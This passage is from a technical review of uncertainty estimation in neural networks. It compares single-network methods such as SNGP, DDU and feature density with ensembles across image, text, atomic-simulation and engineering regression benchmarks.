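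On CIFAR-10, the shallow ensemble and the softmax baseline became much worse calibrated at the lowest level of corruption. In the first version of the paper, SNGP did too. Its ECE rose from 0.005 on clean images to 0.084, about the same as the baseline's. SNGP's inventors had found it clearly better calibrated than an ordinary network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

Mucsányi and colleagues wrote SNGP from scratch three times and got the same results, so a simple programming error is unlikely. But their SNGP formula contains no kernel amplitude, the setting that SNGP's inventors found strongly affects calibration. If they left the amplitude at a default value, their SNGP could not adjust how quickly its confidence falls as its variance rises. They also averaged over 1,000 random draws of the logits instead of using the mean-field formula. Either difference might explain the conflict.

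### Whether an ensemble separates two kinds of uncertainty

The benchmark mainly tests whether one model can give separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble, the standard candidates are mutual information and expected entropy, the two parts of predictive entropy. On ImageNet they measured nearly the same thing, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 across the twelve methods that allow this split.

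Some correlation is natural, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network is trained less on them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by correlating the methods' epistemic scores with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. That correlation was at most 0.45, well below the correlations they observed.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 shows the same problem. When the team trained deep ensembles on the full training set instead of a tenth of it, the average mutual information on test images fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. But expected entropy also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084, even though the test images were just as ambiguous. It must therefore partly reflect a lack of training data.

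Mutual information was often not the best score for OOD detection either. The shallow ensemble was the best of the twelve methods on mildly damaged ImageNet photographs, but with mutual information as its score it did no better than the softmax baseline. On CIFAR-10 its heads hardly disagreed. With a tenth of the training data, their mutual information averaged 0.001, compared with 0.161 for the deep ensemble. The usual explanation, that members make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, therefore can't account for the shallow ensemble's strength in OOD detection.

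The team also used human disagreement to test aleatoric uncertainty. Almost all methods had a rank correlation with it of 0.37 to 0.46. Mahalanobis had essentially none, which is useful if one wants a purely epistemic score. Pairing it with an ordinary network's own uncertainty gives two scores with a correlation of only 0.15. The team considers such pairs more promising than splitting one ensemble's output. DDU is built on the same idea, so the benchmark supports its design even though its density did badly. However, the pair with Mahalanobis is less practical because the Mahalanobis score was only good at detecting the severity of damage on which the team had trained it.

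### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The team repeated the benchmark on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet-28-10. The most important difference was in error detection on corrupted images. On ImageNet, the AUROC for error detection stayed almost constant up to the highest severity, although accuracy fell below 25%. Uncertainty scores could therefore still separate right answers from wrong ones when most answers were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. This was true of every method except Mahalanobis, which was poor at error detection throughout.

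Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's training images are varied enough to prepare a network for damaged images. That is plausible, but the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks also had different designs, and only the ImageNet networks were pretrained.

The order of the methods also changed. For each of thirteen measures, the team ranked all combinations of method and score on each dataset and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

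| Measure | Rank correlation, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.610 |
| rAULC | 0.575 |
| Selective prediction (area under the curve) | 0.531 |
| Error detection (AUROC) | 0.515 |
| OOD detection (AUROC) | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with human uncertainty | 0.084 |

Nine of the thirteen correlations were below 0.5, and the best method also differed on nine measures. The most striking case in the first version's rankings is dropout, which was second of eleven methods at OOD detection on ImageNet and eleventh of twelve on CIFAR-10.

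Small differences between methods lower these correlations. Almost every method is within 0.014 of the baseline, so much of their order is due to chance and would probably not repeat even on a second sample of the same dataset. The correlations are also unstable. The one for OOD detection was −0.289 in the first version of the paper, which had fewer methods and scores, and 0.368 in the final version. The ensemble's members were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, so the ensemble's fall from second place to sixth at OOD detection may be due more to its starting weights than to the difference in images.

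Still, a small lead on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to ImageNet results. This weakens many comparisons between DUMs and ensembles, including most of the evidence that DDU matches small ensembles at OOD detection, where the gaps were usually under 0.01. Larger differences are more likely to hold on ImageNet too. For example, Mahalanobis was last at error detection on both datasets, and the deep ensemble was first at selective prediction on both.

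### Later benchmarks

Few later benchmarks at the scale of ImageNet include both a DUM and an ensemble. *Torch-Uncertainty* has no DUM in its ImageNet comparison, but its ensemble is a fairer test of ensembling because the team repeated the entire training, including the pretraining, for each of the three members. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, extended the question of separating the two kinds of uncertainty to medical images. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares DDU, SNGP and deep ensembles, but on ten more specialised image datasets, including plankton and MRI scans.

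The November 2026 benchmark in *probly* includes both SNGP and deep ensembles, and comes closest to filling the gap. Its OOD images are not corrupted versions of familiar ones, so it can't penalise a network for recognising a familiar object in a slightly blurred image.

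## Rejecting uncertain predictions in text classification

Websites receive more comments than their moderators can read, so a classifier labels most of them and people check the rest. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) studied a system that sends moderators the comments with the least confident classifications. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) studied diagnosis systems that give no answer when their uncertainty is high. In both cases, the uncertainty score determines which texts a person sees. If most of the texts are similar to the training data, the score is needed mainly to identify likely errors.

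Developers usually build a text classifier from a *transformer*, the type of network used in modern language models. They take a transformer already trained on a large body of text, called the *backbone*, and *fine-tune* it by training it further on labelled examples. An ensemble and a DUM therefore often start from the same pretrained network, which affects how their results compare.

### Handing a tenth of the texts to a person

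Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 texts and gets 880 right. A person then takes over the texts with the highest uncertainty. The numbers of errors the person finds are invented, but the resulting accuracies are close to those in a real test described below.

| Texts handed over | Errors among them | Accuracy on the remaining texts | Accuracy including the person's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.0% | 88.0% |
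| 100 | 45 | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| 200 | 75 | 94.4% | 95.5% |

The first tenth rejected contains 45 of the 120 errors, so 75 errors remain among 900 texts. The second tenth contains only 30, so rejecting it improves accuracy less. A random tenth would contain about 12 errors, so rejecting it would leave accuracy on the remaining texts at 88% and raise the combined accuracy only to 89.2%. With a perfect uncertainty score, the first tenth would contain only errors, and rejecting it would raise the combined accuracy to 98%.

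The last column assumes that the person is always right. If the person labelled only 90 of the first 100 texts correctly, combined accuracy would be 91.5% instead of 92.5%. Such mistakes are realistic, because texts that are hard for a classifier to label are often hard for people too. The person also spends time on 55 texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. The 2021 moderation paper proposes measures for both sides of this trade-off: the combined accuracy when moderators can review only a limited number of comments, and how efficiently the model picks comments that need review.

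### Mahalanobis distance against five-member ensembles

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of DUMs and ensembles on this problem in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*. They fine-tuned two transformers, ELECTRA (110 million parameters) and DeBERTa (138 million), on four tasks. Three require a yes-or-no decision about whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The fourth, CoNLL-2003, requires labelling each word in news text to identify names. They used only a tenth of the training data for SST-2 and CoNLL-2003 to imitate a shortage of labels.

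Their ensembles had five members, and dropout averaged 20 forward passes. The DUMs were SNGP and Mahalanobis distance. Unlike the version in the ImageNet benchmark, this Mahalanobis score uses features from a single layer and no OOD data. They also introduced their own variant, which applies spectral normalisation to one layer in the classification head, the small part added on top of the backbone.

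The main measure is the area under the risk–coverage curve (RCC-AUC), where risk is the cumulative loss from wrong predictions as the classifier accepts more and more of its predictions, starting with the most certain. Lower is better. The scale differs between datasets, so the figures are only comparable within a column. These are the averages over six random seeds for ELECTRA, all with the standard training loss:

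| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003, words | CoNLL-2003, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 22.32 | 17.93 | 49.48 | 6.08 | 18.81 |
| Dropout | 14.38 | 14.00 | 42.95 | 6.04 | 15.79 |
| Deep ensemble (5) | 13.01 | 12.13 | 43.73 | 4.16 | 13.93 |
| SNGP | 14.52 | 16.08 | 51.96 | 56.43 | 44.80 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.69 | 13.08 | 41.73 | 10.33 | 17.05 |
| Mahalanobis, spectral normalisation | 13.44 | 11.77 | 40.07 | 7.21 | 17.29 |

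On the three two-class tasks, Mahalanobis distance does about as well as the ensemble. With ELECTRA, the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. With DeBERTa on CoLA, the normalised version is clearly better than the ensemble, at 52.49 against 58.03, with variations of 1.44 and 0.90. SNGP improves on the softmax baseline on MRPC and slightly on SST-2, but not on CoLA.

The team also reported the share of all pairs of predictions in which a wrong prediction gets a lower uncertainty than a right one. If this share is s and the classifier's accuracy is a, the AUROC for error detection is 1 − s/(a(1 − a)). If every method has an accuracy of 88.4% on MRPC, the AUROC is about 0.75 for the softmax baseline, 0.80 for SNGP, 0.82 for both versions of Mahalanobis distance and 0.84 for the ensemble.

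For MRPC, Vazhentsev and colleagues also plotted accuracy with a person labelling the rejected texts, as in the last column of the worked example. Rejecting the most uncertain 20% raised accuracy from 88.4% to 96.0% with dropout, 95.6% with the ensemble, 95.2% with normalised Mahalanobis distance and 94.7% with the softmax baseline. Rejecting 40% raised it to 98.5% with Mahalanobis distance and 98.2% with the ensemble. The MRPC test set has only about 400 sentence pairs, so both gaps between the ensemble and Mahalanobis distance amount to one or two pairs. Choosing between these two methods matters less here than using an uncertainty score that performs better than the softmax baseline.

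### Why a distance score finds errors here

This result is surprising because Mahalanobis distance came last at error detection on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues. However, that version was tuned to detect damaged images, while the text version uses features from the classification head, close to the final decision. The text task also has only two classes. Fine-tuning may leave features that vary mostly along the line between the two class centres, so that an ambiguous sentence ends up unusually far from both, with little irrelevant variation to hide it. The driving study by Williams and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since a feature distance detected errors well there when the same distance decided the label. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these text models.

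The comparison also favours the DUM in some ways. The team chose the settings for normalised Mahalanobis distance by RCC-AUC on held-out data, the same measure it reported. Each ensemble member trained on a random 90% of the training set, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that random resampling made ensembles worse. The members presumably also started from the same pretrained weights, which limits how much they can disagree.

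The ensemble's results also depend on how its uncertainty is scored. The table uses the highest averaged probability. Using the variance of the members' predictions instead raises the ensemble's RCC-AUC from 13.01 to 20.70 on MRPC and from 43.73 to 50.15 on CoLA, roughly the level of the softmax baseline. Like mutual information, variance misses sentences for which every member gives the same uncertain prediction, and these are a common source of errors. *probly* accordingly treats selective prediction as a test of total uncertainty.

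Changing how the single network trains is a remedy that takes less compute than either approach. Adding a penalty for wrong predictions that are more confident than right ones lowered the softmax baseline's RCC-AUC on MRPC from 22.32 to 14.62, which closes about four-fifths of its gap to the ensemble. On CoLA, the penalty made the score worse, raising it from 49.48 to 56.97.

A follow-up paper, *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023), combined an epistemic score with an aleatoric one. The combination outperformed existing methods on toxicity detection and other tasks in which many texts have no clear label.

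### Labelling individual words

The ensemble has a clearer advantage at finding names. With ELECTRA, it is the only method in the table that substantially improves on the softmax baseline for single words, and it also does best for whole sentences. With DeBERTa, its RCC-AUC for words is 3.23, compared with 5.32 for the baseline and 4.83 for Mahalanobis distance.

SNGP does very badly on this task, with a word-level RCC-AUC about nine times the baseline's. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to SNGP being designed to classify whole inputs, not to label sequences. Its classifier was also weaker, with an F1 score of 0.887 on validation data compared with 0.909 for an ordinary ELECTRA. F1 combines the share of names the model found with the share of its finds that were correct. RCC-AUC does not correct for a weaker classifier, but the difference in F1 is too small to explain most of the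 gap in RCC-AUC.

The theory behind SNGP also applies less well to transformers than to residual networks. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that the guarantee of preserved distances does not generally hold for self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another. They also note that SNGP normalises only the penultimate layer of a transformer. Even a perfect guarantee would be of limited use, because small changes to a sentence can reverse its meaning. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* gives the example of adding the word "not", which may move a sentence far from its original meaning.

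### Out-of-scope requests to a chatbot

SNGP did much better in its inventors' experiment on text. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained transformer, to sort requests to a chatbot into 150 kinds, such as those a bank or travel service might handle. The test also included *out-of-scope* requests, which belonged to none of the 150 and which the chatbot should decline. Identifying them is a form of OOD detection. The results are averages over ten seeds.

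| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL | Out-of-scope AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5 | 0.024 | 3.559 | 0.897 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.9 | 0.075 | 3.594 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6 | 0.014 | 1.218 | 0.969 |
| Dropout | 96.1 | 0.021 | 1.658 | 0.938 |
| Deep ensemble (10) | 97.5 | 0.013 | 1.062 | 0.964 |
| SNGP ensemble (10) | 97.4 | 0.009 | 0.918 | 0.973 |

SNGP's inventors report that it beats the ensemble at detecting out-of-scope requests, but the gap of 0.005 is smaller than the variation of 0.01 between seeds, so the two are effectively tied. They also tie on ECE, and the ensemble has better accuracy and NLL. Matching ten networks with one is still a good result, and SNGP clearly improves on an ordinary BERT.

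Spectral normalisation helps much more on text than it did on photographs. Adding it to a model with a Gaussian process layer raises the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and cuts the ECE from 0.075 to 0.014. If it applies to only one layer of BERT, this improvement can't come from preserving distances through the whole network. It may come from regularising the layer just before the Gaussian process.

Finding out-of-scope requests is a different task from rejecting likely errors. A request that could mean either paying a bill or transferring money may closely resemble training examples of both. The chatbot may well misclassify it, but the request is in scope, so flagging it counts as a mistake in a test of out-of-scope detection. The SNGP paper recommends using distance to the boundary between classes to find such ambiguous inputs, and distance to the training data to guard against unfamiliar ones.

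How much the difference matters depends on what users ask. If 100 of 1,000 requests are out of scope and an ordinary BERT classifies 96.5% of the other 900 correctly, it makes about 32 errors on in-scope requests and wrongly answers all 100 out-of-scope ones. A good out-of-scope detector would catch most of these 132 wrong answers. If every request is in scope, only the in-scope errors remain, and an AUROC of 0.969 for out-of-scope detection doesn't measure how well the score would find them.

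### BERT-based DUMs against LSTM ensembles

*Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) tested DDU and SNGP in three languages with different amounts of training data. Both methods used BERT models pretrained on the language in question. The ensemble had a different backbone, consisting of ten LSTMs trained from scratch. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

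The English task uses the same chatbot requests as the SNGP experiment. The Danish task is to find names in news text, with tweets as OOD data. In the Finnish task the model labels each word's part of speech, and the OOD texts include hospital records, forum posts and poetry. Each pair below gives accuracy on familiar text, then AUROC for OOD detection, both for the largest training set.

| Language | Training-set sizes | Ensemble of 10 LSTMs | DDU with BERT | SNGP with BERT |
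|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,000; 12,500; 15,000 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.88 | did not converge |
| Danish | 1,000; 2,000; 4,000 | 0.95 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.22 / 0.86 |
| Finnish | 5,000; 7,500; 10,000 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.54 |

These results compare complete systems that a developer might choose between, so they can't isolate the effect of ensembling. DDU's lead of 0.26 in Danish seems to come from pretraining, because a BERT with dropout also scored 0.86, while a single LSTM scored 0.50. The DDU figures also appear to be based on BERT's softmax probabilities, because Ulmer and colleagues report the best of several scores for each model and do not list density among the best.

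Comparisons within one type of network are more informative. The LSTM ensemble detected OOD text better than a single LSTM in all three languages, by 0.04 in both English and Finnish and by 0.10 in Danish. The study did not include a BERT ensemble, so it does not show whether ensembling would also have helped the pretrained models.

SNGP's failures probably come from Ulmer and colleagues' implementation. They were puzzled that it did not converge on data that its inventors had used successfully, but they had replaced the mean-field formula with random draws and updated the covariance throughout training instead of only in the last epoch. Their DDU model also classified only 79% of the English requests correctly, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary BERT in the SNGP experiment, which suggests that the fine-tuning went badly in general.

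To judge whether uncertainty would help with rejection, Ulmer and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of inputs by uncertainty matched their ranking by loss, where 1 is a perfect match. On English requests, DDU scored 0.87 and the ensemble 0.73. On Danish words, DDU scored 0.56 on news but only 0.25 on tweets, while the ensemble stayed at about 0.45. This might favor the ensemble when text is expected to change after deployment, but there were only 109 tweets, and in Finnish both systems scored lower on out-of-distribution text. The paper's explanation of negative values also contradicts its definition, so these correlations deserve some caution.

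With more training data, the Danish BERT models became more accurate and better at detecting tweets, but their uncertainty on those tweets tracked their mistakes less closely. It tracked them most closely with the smallest training set. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that longer exposure to the task makes a pretrained model lose features that would have signalled uncertainty. If so, a developer who adds training data should recheck the rejection curve on new kinds of text, even if accuracy has improved.

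### Ensembles in 2025

Recent work on text has mainly compared ensembles with other ways of getting several predictions from a network. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) used BERT on SST-2 and found that a deep ensemble of three models performed best overall. Dropout was close in accuracy but worse at detecting OOD text, as were LoRA ensembles, whose members differ only in small add-on weights. *Torch-Uncertainty* also found that an ensemble of three performed better overall than dropout, although their accuracies were nearly equal, at 93.0% and 92.55%.

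In both cases the three members were separate classifiers on top of one shared, fine-tuned BERT, because training three independent BERT models would have taken too much compute. Under the definitions used here, this is closer to a shallow ensemble than a deep one. A fairer test would be to fine-tune several differently pretrained backbones and compare their average with a DUM on one of them, using the same rejection curve.

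## Predicting quantities: atomic simulations and other regression tasks

All the comparisons so far involved classifiers. An ordinary network that predicts a number, such as the force on an atom or the remaining life of a battery, has no softmax and outputs no estimate of its uncertainty. Regression therefore has no counterpart to the softmax baseline, which was hard to beat in several of the classification tests. Calibration is also defined differently for regression, where a model can output a range for each prediction and is well calibrated if, for example, its 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time.

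### Variances, evidence and densities

The simplest single-network method is *mean-variance estimation* (MVE). One network outputs a prediction μ and a variance σ² for each input, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian:

½ · [log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/σ²]

The second term penalizes a small variance where the error is large, and the first keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. The network learns the variance only from its errors on the training data, so MVE measures noise in the data, and training does not determine the variance it predicts for unfamiliar inputs.

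An ensemble can average M networks of this kind. With μ̂ as the mean of their predictions, its variance is

σ̂² = (1/M) · Σ_m (μ_m − μ̂)² + (1/M) · Σ_m σ_m²

The first term measures disagreement among the members and represents epistemic uncertainty. The second is the average noise they predict. If three members predict 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 2.67 + 1 = 3.67. Its 90% range is 12 ± 1.645 · √3.67, or about 8.8 to 15.2. If the members are ordinary networks that output no variance, only the disagreement term is available.

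*Deep evidential regression* tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from one network. It assumes that the true value follows a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, and the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe how plausible different means and variances are. The prediction is γ, and the uncertainties are

aleatoric = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = β / [ν · (α − 1)]

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so ν acts like the number of observations behind the prediction. With β = 4 and α = 3, the aleatoric variance is 2, and the epistemic variance is 2 if ν is 1 but only 0.02 if ν is 100. NatPN also uses a count of imaginary observations, but it derives the count from a feature density, which can't be high everywhere. In evidential regression, ν is an output of the network, and the loss penalises a high ν on wrong predictions only for training data.

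Feature density works much as it does for classifiers, but regression has no classes to fit the Gaussians to, so the user has to choose how many to fit. The resulting score, −log q(z), does not give a range for the prediction, so it is useful only for ranking or rejecting inputs.

### Forces between atoms

Chemists simulate a material by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this many thousands of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so chemists often train a neural network to approximate them. If the simulation reaches an arrangement of atoms that is poorly represented in the training data, errors in the predicted forces can push the atoms into physically impossible positions and ruin the simulation.

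In *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials does not consistently outperform model ensembles*, Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles with MVE, evidential regression and feature density on this problem, using the same type of network throughout. Their ensemble members output no variance, so the ensemble's uncertainty came only from disagreement between the members' predictions. That suits the task, because calculated forces contain almost no noise. With so little noise, MVE should in theory be unsuitable, because it is designed to measure noise.

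The three datasets differ in how far the test structures are from the training data. In rMD17, which covers ten small organic molecules, the training and test structures come from the same simulations. For ammonia, the networks were trained on only 78 structures with energies of up to 5 kcal/mol and tested on 200 with energies of up to 100 kcal/mol. For silica glass, they were trained on 1,590 structures of 699 atoms each and tested on 402 with far higher energies and forces.

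Tan and colleagues used four measures. Two of them, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error and the AUROC for picking out large errors, assess how well uncertainty ranks errors. The miscalibration area compares how many errors fall within a given number of standard deviations with how many should. The fourth is an NLL computed after rescaling each method's uncertainty on validation data. The rescaling is needed because a feature density is not a variance.

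These AUROCs are averaged over the ten familiar molecules. In the first column, any error above the 20th percentile counts as large, so about four-fifths of the test structures are positives. The second column uses the median as the threshold.

| Method | AUROC, 20th percentile | AUROC, median |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (5) | 0.801 | 0.793 |
| MVE | 0.819 | 0.836 |
| Evidential regression | 0.854 | 0.857 |
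| Feature density | 0.766 | 0.751 |

With the first threshold, evidential regression had the highest AUROC on eight of the ten molecules and the ensemble on one, uracil. Evidential regression also did best on every other measure except the miscalibration area. But its uncertainties spanned eight orders of magnitude and fell into two separate tiers, because training drove several of the network's outputs towards zero. The ensemble predicted the forces most accurately and MVE least accurately, so the methods were not ranking the same errors.

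On ammonia the order was almost reversed. The ensemble and feature density beat the other two methods on every measure, and MVE came last on all of them. This would be expected if MVE can predict where its errors are large among familiar structures but not among unfamiliar ones. On silica all four methods ranked errors fairly well, and the best method depended on the measure, although Tan and colleagues thought evidential regression was arguably the worst. They had found the ammonia and silica test structures in trial runs by searching for arrangements with high uncertainty, which may favour whichever uncertainty score guided the search.

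### Using the uncertainty to improve the simulation

An uncertainty score is useful in this field mainly for choosing which new structures to send for an expensive quantum calculation. Tan and colleagues started from training structures x and shifted the atoms by a displacement δ, adjusting δ step by step to maximise

p(x + δ) · U(x + δ)

where U is the method's uncertainty and p falls exponentially as the predicted energy rises. The search therefore looks for arrangements that the network is unsure about but that could plausibly occur. After calculating the correct energies and forces for these arrangements, the team added them to the training set and retrained.

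The first ammonia simulations used the original networks and did not use the uncertainty estimates. The atoms neither collided nor flew apart in 50% of runs with the ensemble, 42% with evidential regression, 33% with feature density and 25% with MVE. Feature density uses an ordinary network trained like a single ensemble member, so the difference between 33% and 50% shows the benefit of averaging the forces.

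Two rounds of sampling added 40 structures for each method. The share of stable runs then rose by 52 percentage points with feature density and by roughly 30 to 40 with the other methods, which left feature density about level with the ensemble. But only the ensemble then accurately predicted the energy barrier that the nitrogen atom must cross when the molecule turns inside out like an umbrella.

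The ensemble had a clearer advantage on silica. After one round, its simulations stayed stable for much longer, while feature density brought a smaller gain. MVE's stable time rose steadily but never reached a picosecond, and evidential regression did not improve at all. Its search had found structures with lower energies than any in the training set, which were little help in a hot simulation. A second round shortened the stable time for both the ensemble and feature density, even though their errors on the test structures had fallen.

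Tan and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently best and that single networks cannot yet consistently match or outperform ensembles. This is a fair conclusion about running a simulation as a whole, but it is less clear for uncertainty alone, because the ensemble ranked third of four at finding large errors in familiar molecules, and much of its advantage elsewhere came from more accurate forces. The ensemble's five networks also needed about five times the training time and memory of a single network. None of the single networks had spectral normalisation or any other constraint to make it distance-aware, so the study does not test methods such as SNGP.

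### When the members are wrong together

Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, used a small example to show how an ensemble's members can all make the same mistake. They trained eight networks to predict the energy of two atoms from the distance between them, using ten training distances. Outside the range of those distances, all eight drifted away from the true curve in nearly the same direction. The direction depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. Mixing several activation functions at random within each network made the members disagree more where they had no data.

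The same team then tested ensembles of eight networks on realistic systems at higher temperatures or energies than in training. For an aluminium surface and for liquid water, the errors were about ten times as large as the ensemble's uncertainty. Covering 90% of the errors required multiplying the uncertainty by 14 for aluminium and 7.7 for water, whereas a well-calibrated Gaussian needs a factor of 1.64. For benzene the factor was 1.4, so the ensemble was not overconfident. However, the benzene ensemble also used a different type of network, so the difference can't be attributed to the material alone.

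Kahle and Zipoli also compared choosing structures by uncertainty with choosing them at random. Choosing by high uncertainty was barely better at finding large errors for aluminium, and somewhat better for water and benzene. Tan and colleagues did not include random selection, so some of the improvement in their simulations may have come from having more data.

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of ensemble on structures increasingly far from the training data. The networks were trained on diamond, graphite and graphene, and each ensemble had 100 members. One was a standard deep ensemble, with different random starts. The other three used random resamples of the data, dropout, and snapshots of a single network at different points in its training. The researchers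 stretched and squeezed diamond by up to 10%, and graphite and graphene by up to 20%, then compared the predicted energies with quantum calculations.

The uncertainty at first rose more slowly than the error as the crystals left the familiar range, then levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. All four kinds of ensemble did this, so neither using a hundred members nor changing how they were made solved the problem. The worst case was diamond. Its energy should rise when the crystal is stretched, but the networks predicted that it would flatten out, and their predictions largely agreed. Most of the correct values lay outside the ensembles' ranges of one standard deviation, whereas a perfectly calibrated range of that width would miss only about a third.

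The activation function is one possible cause. The networks used the hyperbolic tangent, whose output always lies between −1 and 1, and this limits how far the members can disagree. The outputs of the last hidden layer were at those extremes in strongly squeezed graphene, but also near graphene's normal spacing, where the networks had plenty of data. SchNet, a more modern type of network, also showed the same overconfidence and levelling off. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore leave the cause open. Raising the dropout rate widened the ranges, but at 80% the network could no longer learn the shape of the curve.

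They suggest that adding a distance-based measure might help, and their analysis gives some support for this, though they did not test one. When they plotted the numbers that describe each atom's surroundings, the stretched and squeezed diamonds barely overlapped with the training data. A distance-based score could therefore have flagged these structures, even though the ensemble's members made similar predictions for them.

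Kurniawan and colleagues also conclude that an ensemble's uncertainty reliably indicates its accuracy on familiar structures, which seems too strong. The average uncertainty there was about as large as the average error, but uncertainty and error were generally only weakly correlated, except in the ensemble built on resampled data.

### SNGP on batteries and engines

SNGP needs little change for regression because its Gaussian process layer provides a mean and a variance. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* compared it with ensembles on predicting how many cycles batteries and aircraft engines have left before failure. The battery ensemble had 15 members, each predicting a mean and a variance. The second and third battery sets differ substantially from the training data. RMSE is the root mean squared error in cycles, and ECE is the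 average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the model's prediction intervals. Each pair gives the ensemble's result, then SNGP's.

| Test set | RMSE | NLL | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries, first set | 137.3 / 148.1 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 10.5 / 21.5 |
| Batteries, second set | 205.1 / 249.3 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 13.5 / 12.7 |
| Batteries, third set | 183.9 / 258.9 | 5.7 / 5.9 | 9.8 / 9.3 |
| Engine 11 | 8.5 / 8.9 | 2.3 / 4.8 | 15.1 / 15.9 |
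| Engine 14 | 7.4 / 9.3 | 2.2 / 4.4 | 5.8 / 13.0 |
| Engine 15 | 4.8 / 6.8 | 1.8 / 3.1 | 14.9 / 8.5 |

The ensemble has better RMSE and NLL than SNGP on all six test sets. SNGP has lower ECE on three, but on the two battery sets its lead is much smaller than the variation between runs. SNGP also gave a large uncertainty to almost every battery, including those similar to the training data. Its good ECE on the unfamiliar sets may therefore only mean that the wide ranges it usually gives happened to fit those sets. The comparison did not tune the methods individually, and SNGP's calibration is known to depend on its settings.

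### Keeping a 90% range valid under shift

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran the broadest regression test in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They assembled twelve image datasets, six synthetic and six real, and measured how often each method's 90% ranges contained the true value. Before testing, they moved both ends of every range by a constant chosen so that exactly 90% of the validation targets fell inside. They corrected every method this way, so the kind of tuning differences that made SNGP's results on photographs hard to interpret matter less here.

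Their ensemble averaged five networks, each predicting a mean and a variance. The alternative combined one such network with a feature density made of four Gaussians, and rejected an image when its density was lower than that of 95% of the validation images. Gustafsson and colleagues also let the ensemble reject images by the same rule, using disagreement among its members instead of density. The table shows coverage, which should be 0.90, for two of the shifted synthetic datasets, one unshifted one and all six real ones. For methods that could reject images, brackets give the share that they did not reject.

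| Task | One network | Ensemble (5) | One network, rejects by density | Ensemble, rejects by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells, no shift | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.905 (95%) | 0.896 (95%) |
| Counting cells, new extreme counts | 0.544 | 0.587 | 0.890 (54%) | 0.660 (75%) |
| Angle of a chair, new extreme angles | 0.623 | 0.617 | 0.902 (66%) | 0.752 (77%) |
| Wealth from satellite images | 0.845 | 0.866 | 0.851 (94%) | 0.850 (87%) |
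| Heart volume from ultrasound | 0.731 | 0.796 | 0.752 (71%) | 0.763 (69%) |
| Brain tumour size | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.884 (97%) | 0.877 (98%) |
| Skin lesion size | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.822 (85%) | 0.819 (78%) |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | 0.589 | 0.549 | 0.596 (91%) | 0.555 (95%) |
| Building area in aerial photos | 0.699 | 0.812 | 0.765 (65%) | 0.838 (57%) |

Feature density works almost perfectly on the synthetic shifts. The chair networks were trained on angles between 15 and 75 degrees and tested on angles from 0 to 90, so about two-thirds of the test images were familiar. Feature density accepted 66% of the test images and kept its coverage at 0.90. The ensemble's coverage was only 0.617, close to the 0.60 it would have scored by covering 90% of the familiar angles and none of the new ones.

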